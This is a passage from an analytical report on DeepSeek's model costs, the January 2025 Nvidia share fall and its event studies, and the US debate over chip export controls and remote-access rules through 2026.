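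A company can still add safeguards after distillation. The US government has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of large-scale distillation, yet V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refuse almost all direct requests for serious harm, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

### A faster release schedule

Lighter safety work could still help DeepSeek by letting it release models sooner. This would make it seem less far behind, but would have less effect on how much it spends.

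NIST reported in May 2026 that V4-Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, based on the release dates of models with similar abilities. If an American company tested each finished model for two months and DeepSeek released its own immediately, an eight-month gap between releases would mean a ten-month gap between finished models. The same delay would matter more for GLM-5.2 because its gap is shorter. CAISI found it similar to an American model released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity to one released only four months earlier.

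The effect on cost would be small. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, two months of progress make a model about 1.3 times cheaper to train, well short of the four- to ninefold gap between V3 and Sonnet.

Chinese companies appear to release models without waiting to publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Measuring how much time they gained by not waiting would require knowing when Chinese and American developers finished their models and when they released them.

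## How the cost story spread and moved the stock market

Nvidia lost a record amount of market value on January 27, 2025, a month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost and a week after it released R1. Share prices should respond to new information, but the cost figure was no longer new.

### Why the news took a month

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost |
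| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US market holiday |
| January 24 | Nvidia closes at $142.62 |
| January 26 | DeepSeek's free app becomes the most-downloaded in Apple's US store |
| January 27 | Nvidia closes at $118.58 |
| January 28 | US Google searches for "DeepSeek" peak |

The share prices come from The American Bazaar, and the dates for the app and the searches come from *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary study from Singapore Management University. V3 had interested mainly people in the industry, but R1 came with a free app that anyone could try. The app showed the model's reasoning, which was unusual at the time. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, share prices moved only after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses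 of the model had circulated.

Attention on social media also grew in two stages. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked mentions of DeepSeek among 17 groups of Bluesky users, from AI researchers to marine biologists. Mentions rose slightly after January 20 in the groups closest to AI but stayed largely flat until January 27 in groups farther from the subject. Activity peaked on January 28 in 10 of the 11 groups with enough data. Much of the public attention therefore came during or after the market's fall, which was itself big news and probably helped spread the cost story.

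Huynh and colleagues also estimated how many people picked up the topic from outside the network. On January 27, economists who didn't follow anyone already posting about DeepSeek started posting about it at 342 times the usual rate. For AI researchers, the figure was only 19 times, partly because they had already been discussing the company. Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, but the difference is consistent with most economists hearing about DeepSeek from the news.

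The stereotype of cheap Chinese goods that Amodei blamed in his ChinaTalk interview cannot explain the delay, because it would have applied equally to V3 in December. The stereotype fits better with the lack of alarm over Google's cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

### One figure, many comparisons

The $6 million figure hardly changed as it spread, but the American figures that people compared it with varied widely. On the day of the fall, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) put it at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1, which implies $120 million to $200 million for o1. A day later, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quoted a note from the bank Mizuho that put DeepSeek's training and inference costs at a hundredth of those of a recent OpenAI model. In April 2026, The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash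 Nvidia's $5tn party?* compared the same $6 million with more than $6 billion for OpenAI. Depending on the article, DeepSeek appeared to be anywhere from 20 to 1,000 times cheaper.

Mizuho's ratio would mean that OpenAI had spent about $560 million on training one model, more than Denain and Wu's estimate for all of its final training runs in 2024. The ratio also looks too high for inference, since o1's list price was only 27 times R1's. The National's $6 billion is more plausible as a company's total spending than as the cost of one model. Taboga makes a better comparison, using Stanford's estimates of the compute cost of single models, which are $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. By those estimates, GPT-4 cost about 14 times as much as V3, though it was 21 months older, and the Llama model cost about 30 times as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer rival, cost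 only about four to nine times as much as V3.

Some of the skepticism was just as confused. Confino reported that most analysts thought the true cost was far higher, largely because DeepSeek had built on open models from OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek used Meta's Llama for some of the small models it distilled from R1, but not for R1 itself.

The mistakes lasted. The National still gave $6 million as the cost of R1. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic paper, gave the same figure and described DeepSeek as cutting the cost of a training run from more than $100 million to single-digit millions.

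### What fell on January 27

Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. The table combines closing figures from *AI Stock Rout* (Taboga, Hansen and Alpert, 2025) and Intuition's *DeepSeek’s market shock*.

| Group | Change on the day |
|---|---|
| Chip companies | Marvell −19%, Nvidia −17%, Broadcom −17%, Micron −11% |
| Power companies and suppliers | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −22%, Constellation −21% |
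| Large technology companies | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |
| Wider market | Nasdaq 100 −3.0%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

European chip companies with AI business fell 7% to 10%, according to *Despite DeepSeek Disruption, European Chipmakers to See Healthy Demand* (Correonero, 2025). Power companies fell as much as chipmakers because investors had bid up their shares, expecting data centers to need a lot of electricity. Companies that could benefit from cheaper AI mostly did better. This pattern suggests that investors had not lost faith in AI but expected the world to need less computing for it.

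### What the event studies found

An event study measures how far a share's return departs from what the rest of the market would predict. In the simplest version:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from the share's earlier returns. If β is 2, α is zero and the market falls 1.5%, the share should fall 3%. If it falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers then add up the daily abnormal returns over a chosen window.

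| Study | Companies | Window | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 733 US companies that had discussed generative AI, compared with 2,741 that had not | January 21–28 | +1.2% |
| Zhao | US AI providers and hardware makers | January 21–28 | −4.6% |
| Li | 152 Chinese AI companies, measured against large Chinese shares | R1's release and the next ten trading days | +5.9% |
| Li | The same companies, measured against smaller Chinese shares | The same | +1.1% |

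Zhao examined companies that might use generative AI, such as publishers and business services, and counted a company as exposed if it had mentioned the technology in a call with investors in 2023 or 2024. The exposed companies were worth $16.7 trillion, so their 1.2% gain came to about $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The gain was larger for companies with tight finances and those with secrets to protect, which fits the idea that they valued a cheap model they could run on their own machines. The gain did not reverse over the following month.

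Exposed companies also became more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek's or similar models, and to use DeepSeek in their published code. Zhao still accepts that the share prices alone cannot rule out hype. The effect was stronger in China, where 23% of the more than 900 listed companies that Zhao asked had already deployed DeepSeek.

Li's Chinese result in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* is weaker than it looks. Li's table counts each company 11 times, once for each day in the window, which makes the results seem about 3.3 times more certain than they are. After correcting for this, the 5.9% gain is still statistically significant, at least if the companies' returns were independent, but the 1.1% gain is not. Over 20 days, the result is either a 3.6% gain or a 4.2% loss, depending on the benchmark.

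In Li's breakdown, Chinese suppliers of computing equipment and services gained 15.1% over the ten-day window, compared with 4.9% for companies that apply AI. Hardware suppliers in the United States fell. If R1 had convinced investors everywhere that AI would need less hardware, Chinese suppliers should have fallen too. Investors may have expected DeepSeek to bring business to Chinese suppliers in particular.

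*Silicon Disruption* (2025), a study of US chipmakers, also found a significant fall after R1's release. But no event study can show why investors sold. Nvidia's shares would have fallen whether investors expected AI to need fewer chips, expected American developers to lose business to DeepSeek and cut their orders, feared that Washington would tighten limits on sales to China, or sold only because others were selling. An abnormal return combines all these effects with those of any other news in the window, such as company earnings and the $500 billion Stargate data center project that President Trump had announced the week before.

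Comparing companies narrows the possible causes a little. Tighter export limits would not have reduced American data centers' need for electricity, so they cannot explain why Vistra lost more than a quarter of its value. Statements from the time help more, and Taboga relies on market commentary for the view that DeepSeek's claims of cheap training, and not just the model's abilities, caused some of the selling.

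The choice of date is also a problem. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies 29 AI model releases and finds that shares with high exposure to AI usually do better than others around the release dates. It lists R1 twice, once for its release on January 20 and once for its "market recognition" on January 27. Choosing January 27 because prices fell that day guarantees that a study will find a fall.

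### Testing the reasoning behind the fall

The fall in chip and power shares makes sense if investors believed that DeepSeek had made leading models far cheaper to build, that other developers would make the same savings and then buy fewer chips, and that Nvidia and the power companies would earn less as a result.

DeepSeek had made a cheaper model, but the saving was much smaller than most press comparisons implied, and the usual fall in AI costs could explain much of it. An investor who already expected costs to fall fourfold a year had little reason to change their forecasts.

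The idea that others would make the same savings was sound. DeepSeek had published its methods, and Confino reported that analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer expected cloud companies to adopt any that worked. American developers were also making similar savings independently.

The weakest part of investors' reasoning was the prediction that chip purchases would fall, which assumed that developers wanted a fixed amount of AI and would keep any savings. Developers had usually spent their savings on better models, as DeepSeek itself later did with V4-Pro. Investors also drew conclusions about chip demand from a training cost, although inference needs chips too, and the success of a reasoning model like R1 suggested that each answer would need more computing.

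Lower demand would eventually have hurt Nvidia's profits, but perhaps not soon. Brian Colello, a strategist at the research firm Morningstar, told Hansen and Alpert that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If so, another customer would have bought the chips from any canceled order.

### The Jevons paradox

Some analysts predicted the opposite of what the sellers feared. Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James thought more efficient AI "could ultimately drive greater demand for compute resources" as more companies found uses for it. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century British economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal.

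Whether it applies depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Suppose the compute needed for a task falls by a factor of k, and the number of tasks rises by a factor of kᵉ, where e is the elasticity of demand. Total compute then changes by:

kᵉ ÷ k = kᵉ⁻¹

If the cost of a task falls tenfold and e is 0.5, people run 3.2 times as many tasks and total compute falls by 68%. If e is 1.5, they run 32 times as many and total compute more than triples. Investors who sold were in effect betting that e was below 1.

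| | Early 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April | $44 billion | $82 billion | 1.9x |
| Weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (January 2025 and July 2026) | 0.53 trillion | 58 trillion | 109x |
| Part of those tokens from closed models of the four leading US developers | 0.34 trillion | 13.2 trillion | 39x |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute budgets were also growing roughly three- to fourfold a year. Anyone who sold Nvidia because they expected chip sales to shrink within a year or so was wrong.

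Taboga goes further and calls the growth in Nvidia's revenue "Jevons paradox in practice", but the figures don't establish that efficiency caused the growth, as the paradox requires. Spending might have risen just as fast without it, because investors were putting large sums into AI, companies were competing with one another, and AI agents were using far more tokens per task. Cheaper tokens helped make agents affordable, so efficiency probably caused some of the growth, but nobody has measured how much. Nvidia's revenue also depends on chip prices as well as the number sold, and OpenRouter is a single marketplace that may have grown partly by attracting customers from elsewhere.

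### The case that the fall was reasonable

Nvidia's later success does not prove that its shareholders were foolish to sell. A share price reflects an average over many possible futures, and Nvidia's price in January 2025 depended on years of rapid growth. If investors came to see a one-in-four chance that more efficient AI would eventually wipe out two thirds of Nvidia's value, the shares should have fallen by:

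¼ × ⅔ ≈ 17%

That is almost exactly what happened. Those odds are made up to match the fall, but they show that investors did not need to think a collapse in demand was likely.

Nvidia's shares may also have been overpriced beforehand. Hansen and Alpert report that Morningstar had estimated they were worth $130 each and kept that estimate after the fall. By that measure, the shares went from 10% overpriced on Friday to 9% underpriced on Monday. DeepSeek's arrival as a competitor was also real news. If a Chinese company could give away a model nearly as good as the best American ones, American developers might earn less and have less money for chips.

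The timing weakens this defense. If cheap training was the reason to sell, investors could have sold in December. In January they learned that V3's base model could support a reasoning model close to o1, and that millions of people wanted to use the new model. Both facts made DeepSeek a more serious rival, but growing demand for AI was an odd reason to sell chip and power companies. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone" the same day.

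### Why V4 caused no panic

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and Nvidia's shares rose 4.3% to a record close of $208.26, 76% above their close on January 27, 2025. V4 appeared to be worse news for Nvidia than R1 had been. V4-Pro was priced below the leading American models, and The National reported that DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, though DeepSeek had not said so.

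Observers offered several reasons for the calm:

- Investors had grown used to cheap models, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, which said that analysts had widely seen the 2025 shock as a "black swan", an event that nobody had planned for.
- V4 was a disappointment. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that it clearly trailed the leading American models and might not beat the best Chinese ones.
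- The chipmaker Intel had just reported far better results than expected. Its shares rose 24% that day, and Choe (2026), in *Intel’s blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987*, credits Intel with leading the whole market up.
- The Chinese and American AI industries had drifted apart, so news from one mattered less to the other. The newsletter writer Weijin suggests this in *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*.

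Intel's results are the best explanation for the size of the rise. Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) also links Nvidia's record to them, and *Stock Market Update* (2026), a summary from Briefing.com, shows that chip shares had already gained 38.6% since the end of March. But good results at Intel would hardly have prevented a panic if investors had still believed that a cheap Chinese model meant fewer chip sales. After R1, investors had watched Nvidia's sales grow for more than a year while AI became cheaper, which supports the view that they had learned from that episode. However, V4's mediocre performance would have produced the same calm, so one day's trading is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

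V4 also had no equivalent of the $5.576 million figure. The National noted that DeepSeek's spending on the new models was unclear, so journalists had no startling training cost to put in a headline.

Three months later, a stronger Chinese model did coincide with a market fall. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with abilities and prices close to those of the best American models. Taboga found that the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, the same as in January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. Moonshot's Chinese competitors lost the most, with Z.ai down 35% and MiniMax down 17%. He suggests that investors saw K3 as one more supplier of advanced AI, whereas they had seen R1 as evidence that AI needed fewer chips.

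This comparison is only suggestive, because the July fall also coincided with company earnings, a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore doesn't estimate how much of the fall K3 caused. TechTimes, which he cites, did attribute the losses to K3 in its headline "Kimi K3 wipes $3.3 trillion from chip stocks".

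## How each explanation shaped the export control debate

During the investor debate over whether AI would need fewer chips, policymakers in Washington argued about whether it still made sense to restrict chip exports to China. Every side cited DeepSeek, because each policy depended on a claim about why its V3 and R1 models were so good.

On January 29, 2025, Brookings argued that export controls might be speeding up China's progress. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors strict controls, reached the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The dispute was still going in November 2026, when a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on "capabilities extracted from American models".

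| Position | Causal claim behind it | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls failed | Efficient methods can replace large numbers of chips | Brookings, Chinese state media |
| The controls backfired | Scarcity made Chinese companies more inventive | Brookings, Angela Zhang, Nvidia's chief executive |
| The controls were too loose | DeepSeek relied on chips it had stockpiled, bought through gaps in the rules or smuggled | RAND, CSIS, members of Congress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
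| The controls work and now matter more | Developers reinvest their savings in better models, so those with the most chips stay ahead | Amodei, Foundation for American Innovation, RAND, CSIS |
| The real leak is distillation | Chinese models owe much of their quality to American models | White House officials, House Homeland Security Committee |

Some of these positions are compatible. RAND and CSIS both thought the early rules had been too loose and that better ones would work.

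Several authors had also made up their minds before R1 appeared. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. Two of Brookings' objections, the black market in chips and the use of chips in foreign data centers, were unrelated to DeepSeek's methods.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a commercial reason to oppose the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. His version of the backfire claim is mainly about Chinese chips. V3 is poor evidence for it, because DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips.

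### The claim that the controls backfired

Brookings argued that engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, and that by limiting China's supply, the controls pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient ways to train models. Once China can also make advanced chips, Brookings reasoned, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings said its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. Those figures have held up well, but the claim that the controls caused the efficiency is doubtful.

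The best evidence for that step is DeepSeek's work on communication between chips. According to its V3 report, the engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 just to move data. Opponents of the backfire claim accept that the H800's limits encouraged such work. CSIS calls the argument true "in one sense", and the Foundation for American Innovation sees some truth in the saying that necessity is the mother of invention.

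DeepSeek's engineering work mostly compensated for the slower links that the export controls had imposed. Faster links would have let DeepSeek get the same result with less effort. The workaround shows that skilled engineers could overcome this restriction, but not that the restriction helped them.

The origins of DeepSeek's main techniques also weaken the claim.

| Technique | Origin | Connection to the controls |
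|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Introduced in 1991; in Google's large language models by 2021 | Older than the controls |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia built support for it into the H100, announced in March 2022 | Older than the controls, though DeepSeek improved it |
| Multi-token prediction | Researchers at Meta, 2024 | Came from a company with plenty of chips |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Possible, but it saves memory, and an H800 has as much memory as an H100 |
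| Communication software | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Likely, because of the H800's slow links |

Dates alone cannot rule out the possibility that scarcity encouraged DeepSeek to push an old idea like mixture of experts further than others had.

RAND adds that if having less compute really led to better innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field, not a company that had put more than $500 million into chips. This argument refutes only the crudest version of the claim, because a moderate shortage might still help a company with enough money and talent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers short of compute look for different methods, which gives this milder version some theoretical support, although nobody has tested it.

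A proper test would compare how quickly Chinese and American developers became more efficient before and after the controls. The nearest evidence comes from Mertens and colleagues, who rated Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, far more efficient than DeepSeek. That comparison is rough because their measure also credits developers with savings from distillation.

### How short of chips DeepSeek was

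Critics of the backfire claim use two arguments that are hard to reconcile. Amodei denied that DeepSeek was much more constrained than American companies, which would mean the controls could not have been the main cause of its inventiveness. CSIS and the Foundation for American Innovation quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If Liang was right, DeepSeek faced the scarcity that the backfire claim requires.

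Amodei probably understated DeepSeek's chip shortage. He guessed that its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. But most of those chips were supposedly H20s, so the fleet would equal only about 24,500 H100s. That is roughly an eighth of the 200,000 that CSIS counts in a single data center at Elon Musk's xAI.

Both men can be right. DeepSeek had more than enough chips to train V3, which needed 2,048, but too few for the larger models and many experiments Liang wanted. The shortage would then have limited DeepSeek's plans more than it affected V3.

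CSIS also reports Liang as saying that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of H800s. That looks like a misattribution by a defender of the controls. In ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview, Liang gives the same range but different causes. He estimated that the best Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because of weaker data.

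If CSIS was citing the same remark, it is weak evidence that the H800 held China back, but it weakens the backfire claim in another way, because the head of DeepSeek still thought Chinese companies were less efficient than the best foreign ones nearly two years after the first controls.

### Why V3 came too early to test the 2023 rule

The first controls, in October 2022, did not work as planned. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that met the limits. They did not know that Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links enough to meet the limit, then sold them as A800s. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

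Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, though that figure includes chips that few people used for AI.

V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was too loose and says little about the 2023 rule. RAND argues that if the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which do 6.7 times less arithmetic per second than H100s. V3's final run would then have taken:

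2.788 million GPU-hours × 6.7 ≈ 18.7 million GPU-hours

Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year instead of 57 days. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s. These figures somewhat overstate the penalty, because H20s have fast links and would have spent less time idle. DeepSeek could still have trained V3 under a stricter rule, but it would have taken longer or cost more.

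Delaying a rule after news of it gets out has a similar effect to writing it badly. In July 2024, news came out that Washington planned to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, but the restriction did not come until December. RAND thinks China used those months to stockpile enough memory to supply its own chip production for some time.

The Foundation for American Innovation expected the 2023 rule to have more effect later. The rule bars the export of chips above a fixed level of performance, and each new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. As new generations arrive and old stockpiles in China wear out, the gap widens between what American and Chinese companies can buy. In January 2025, Nvidia had only recently begun delivering its Blackwell chips, so the controls had not had time to "fully bite".

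This is a sound reason not to judge the 2023 rule by V3, but it could also be used to defend the controls indefinitely, whatever their results. By May 2026, V4-Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to NIST. Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind, so the gap had not clearly grown. That does not prove that the rule failed, because in the meantime Chinese companies had bought H20s, rented chips abroad and obtained smuggled ones, and DeepSeek had begun to use Huawei's. Nobody has therefore been able to observe the effect of a rule that kept advanced chips out of reach for several years.

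### Whether efficiency makes the controls matter more

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". DeepSeek's own use of better methods to build larger models supports his premise that developers reinvest their savings, but that premise alone does not establish his conclusion about export controls.

In an example from the same essay, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Suppose an American company spends $100 million and a Chinese one $10 million, and a new method then makes training four times as efficient for both. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a fourfold increase in efficiency adds about 12. The American model now solves 72% of the tasks and the Chinese one 52%.

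The American lead is still 20 points, so efficiency has not changed how useful the controls are for staying ahead. But if the purpose had been to prevent China from having a model that solves half of the tasks, the controls would have stopped working.

Amodei also argued that export controls matter more because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He argued that DeepSeek's fleet didn't show the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop China from getting tens of thousands of chips. His case therefore depends on a forecast about powerful AI, and V3's training cost is only weak evidence for or against it.

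CSIS offers two arguments that depend less on such a forecast. The first is that DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies mostly don't, so American companies can apply DeepSeek's improvements to far more chips, while DeepSeek cannot copy all of theirs. The second is that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it sold to China would have been one fewer for another customer, most likely an American one. The second argument holds however DeepSeek achieved its efficiency, but only while chips are scarce.

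### The reasons officials gave

The US government changed its chip policy repeatedly after January 2025, sometimes making it stricter and sometimes looser.

| Decision | Effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: license required for the H20 | Stricter | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025: AI Diffusion Rule shelved | Looser | It would have harmed relations with dozens of countries |
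| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Part of trade talks involving rare-earth magnets |
| September 2025: restrictions extended to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones | Stricter | Closing loopholes |
| November 2025: that extension suspended for a year | Looser | Trade deal with China |
| January 2026: H200 sales considered case by case | Looser | Strengthening the American technology industry |
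| November 2026: license required for large-scale remote access | Stricter | Chinese companies could avoid the controls by using data centers abroad |

Neither DeepSeek nor distillation appears in any of these explanations. Either may still have influenced officials, who may leave out a motive, but showing that would require other evidence.

### The H20 and its reversal

The evidence is strongest for the H20 restriction. Within about a week of the fall in Nvidia's share price, Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation had all used DeepSeek to argue for restricting the chip. In late January, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on China also cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting it. At his confirmation hearing on January 29, Lutnick told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

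The government told Nvidia about the license requirement on April 9, ten weeks later. DeepSeek had clearly given supporters of a ban a strong argument, but no public document shows that it was the deciding factor. The committee's own report on DeepSeek cannot have been, because it came out a week after the government told Nvidia.

By July, the administration had agreed to let H20 sales resume. Lutnick, who had complained about DeepSeek's chips in January, described the sales as part of a trade deal. China's control over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, explains the reversal better than DeepSeek's abilities and methods, which had not changed in a way that would account for it.

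The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to much of the world. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, shortly before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have prompted it. The Trump administration's stated objection was diplomatic, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade restrictions. Officials complained that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

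According to International Trade Insights (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, also suspended the September 2025 rule on companies owned by blacklisted ones as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension took effect on November 10.

### The H200

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS published the rule the following month. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The government was prepared to license a chip at least as good as the ones DeepSeek was suspected of smuggling, less than a year after members of Congress had accused the company of evading the controls.

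BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number that American customers have received, and requires that sales to China not delay any American order. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers and a US laboratory to test the chips before they leave the country. The first two conditions address the same concern as CSIS's argument that chips sold to China reduce American supply, though BIS does not cite CSIS or DeepSeek.

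Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *News and Updates*. His reasoning is close to Nvidia's and does not depend on any explanation of V3. But anyone who accepts Amodei's view that chips decide who leads in AI would have had reason to oppose the decision.

### The rule on remote access

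Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use banned chips by renting time on them abroad. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. At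 the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI used to check V3's training, one H800 scores:

1,500 × 8 = 12,000

The threshold therefore equals about 1,000 H800s, roughly half the cluster that trained V3. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the government sees a risk of diversion to China.

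The idea for the rule was older than R1. The House had passed a bill on remote access in 2024, though the Senate had not acted on it. The rule can look like a delayed response to R1 because the Foundation for American Innovation used DeepSeek to argue for a similar measure in January 2025. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) mentioned neither DeepSeek nor distillation, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

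A more recent event explains the timing better. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) alleges that about $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Attention has focused on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer whose chief executive is an alleged Chinese spy. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

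In May 2026, after months of pressure to close this gap, BIS issued guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that the problem emerged after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS replied that the license requirements had been in place since 2023. If Chinese companies did obtain chips this way, the government's decisions in 2025 help explain it, while DeepSeek's efficiency in 2024 does not.

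Supporters of stricter controls welcomed the rule without mentioning DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, had accused DeepSeek of evading controls the year before, but in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) he spoke only of loopholes that China had used for years. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) blamed Washington for "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Both statements take the "too loose" position, whose supporters no longer needed DeepSeek as their main example.

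The facts behind the scandal are still uncertain. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Senators questioned Huang four days later, and McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that important questions remain unanswered and that the number of diverted chips is among the points in dispute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly. That tension explains the back-and-forth since 2025 better than any change in what people believed about DeepSeek.

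### Distillation as a reason for policy

Distillation has had a more visible effect on official documents, but mostly on those about distillation itself. It was the central concern of the White House memo of April 2026 and the security agencies' advisory of September. The House Homeland Security Committee report devotes one set of recommendations to penalizing "illicit extraction". The report also gives other reasons for the spread of Chinese models in the United States, including low prices and the lack of an equally good open American alternative.

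Some of the early evidence for distillation was weaker than it seemed. CSIS called the case against DeepSeek "quite strong" because DeepSeek's models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were. Deliberate copying could produce such answers, but so could training on web pages that contain ChatGPT's writing, and DeepSeek says V3's training data included such pages.

Newer evidence, though from a single anonymous source, suggests that blocking distillation can slow a company down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The source blamed this partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation.

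Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times that size. The remote-access rule cannot have caused this release, because it took effect only four days earlier, too short a time to design and train such a model. The timing could still make the release look like another case of restrictions leading to invention. Earlier restrictions may have contributed, but separating their effect from ordinary progress would again require a comparison with what Z.ai would have built without them.

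Members of Congress have used DeepSeek's name most directly in a bill to keep its app off government devices. That bill concerned the security of users' data, not the company's chips or the cost of its models. Further chip legislation seems likely, and Tao reports that Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for it in the next Congress.

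## How misattribution distorts forecasts of compute governance

Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or setting thresholds on compute. Anyone who proposes such a limit has to forecast how much it will hold a developer back and for how long, and the forecast depends on why models like V3 were cheap. If costs are falling for everyone, every fixed limit weakens with time. If a company stays close to American developers by copying their models, a limit on its chips will look weak only while the copying lasts.

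### Who gains when training gets cheaper

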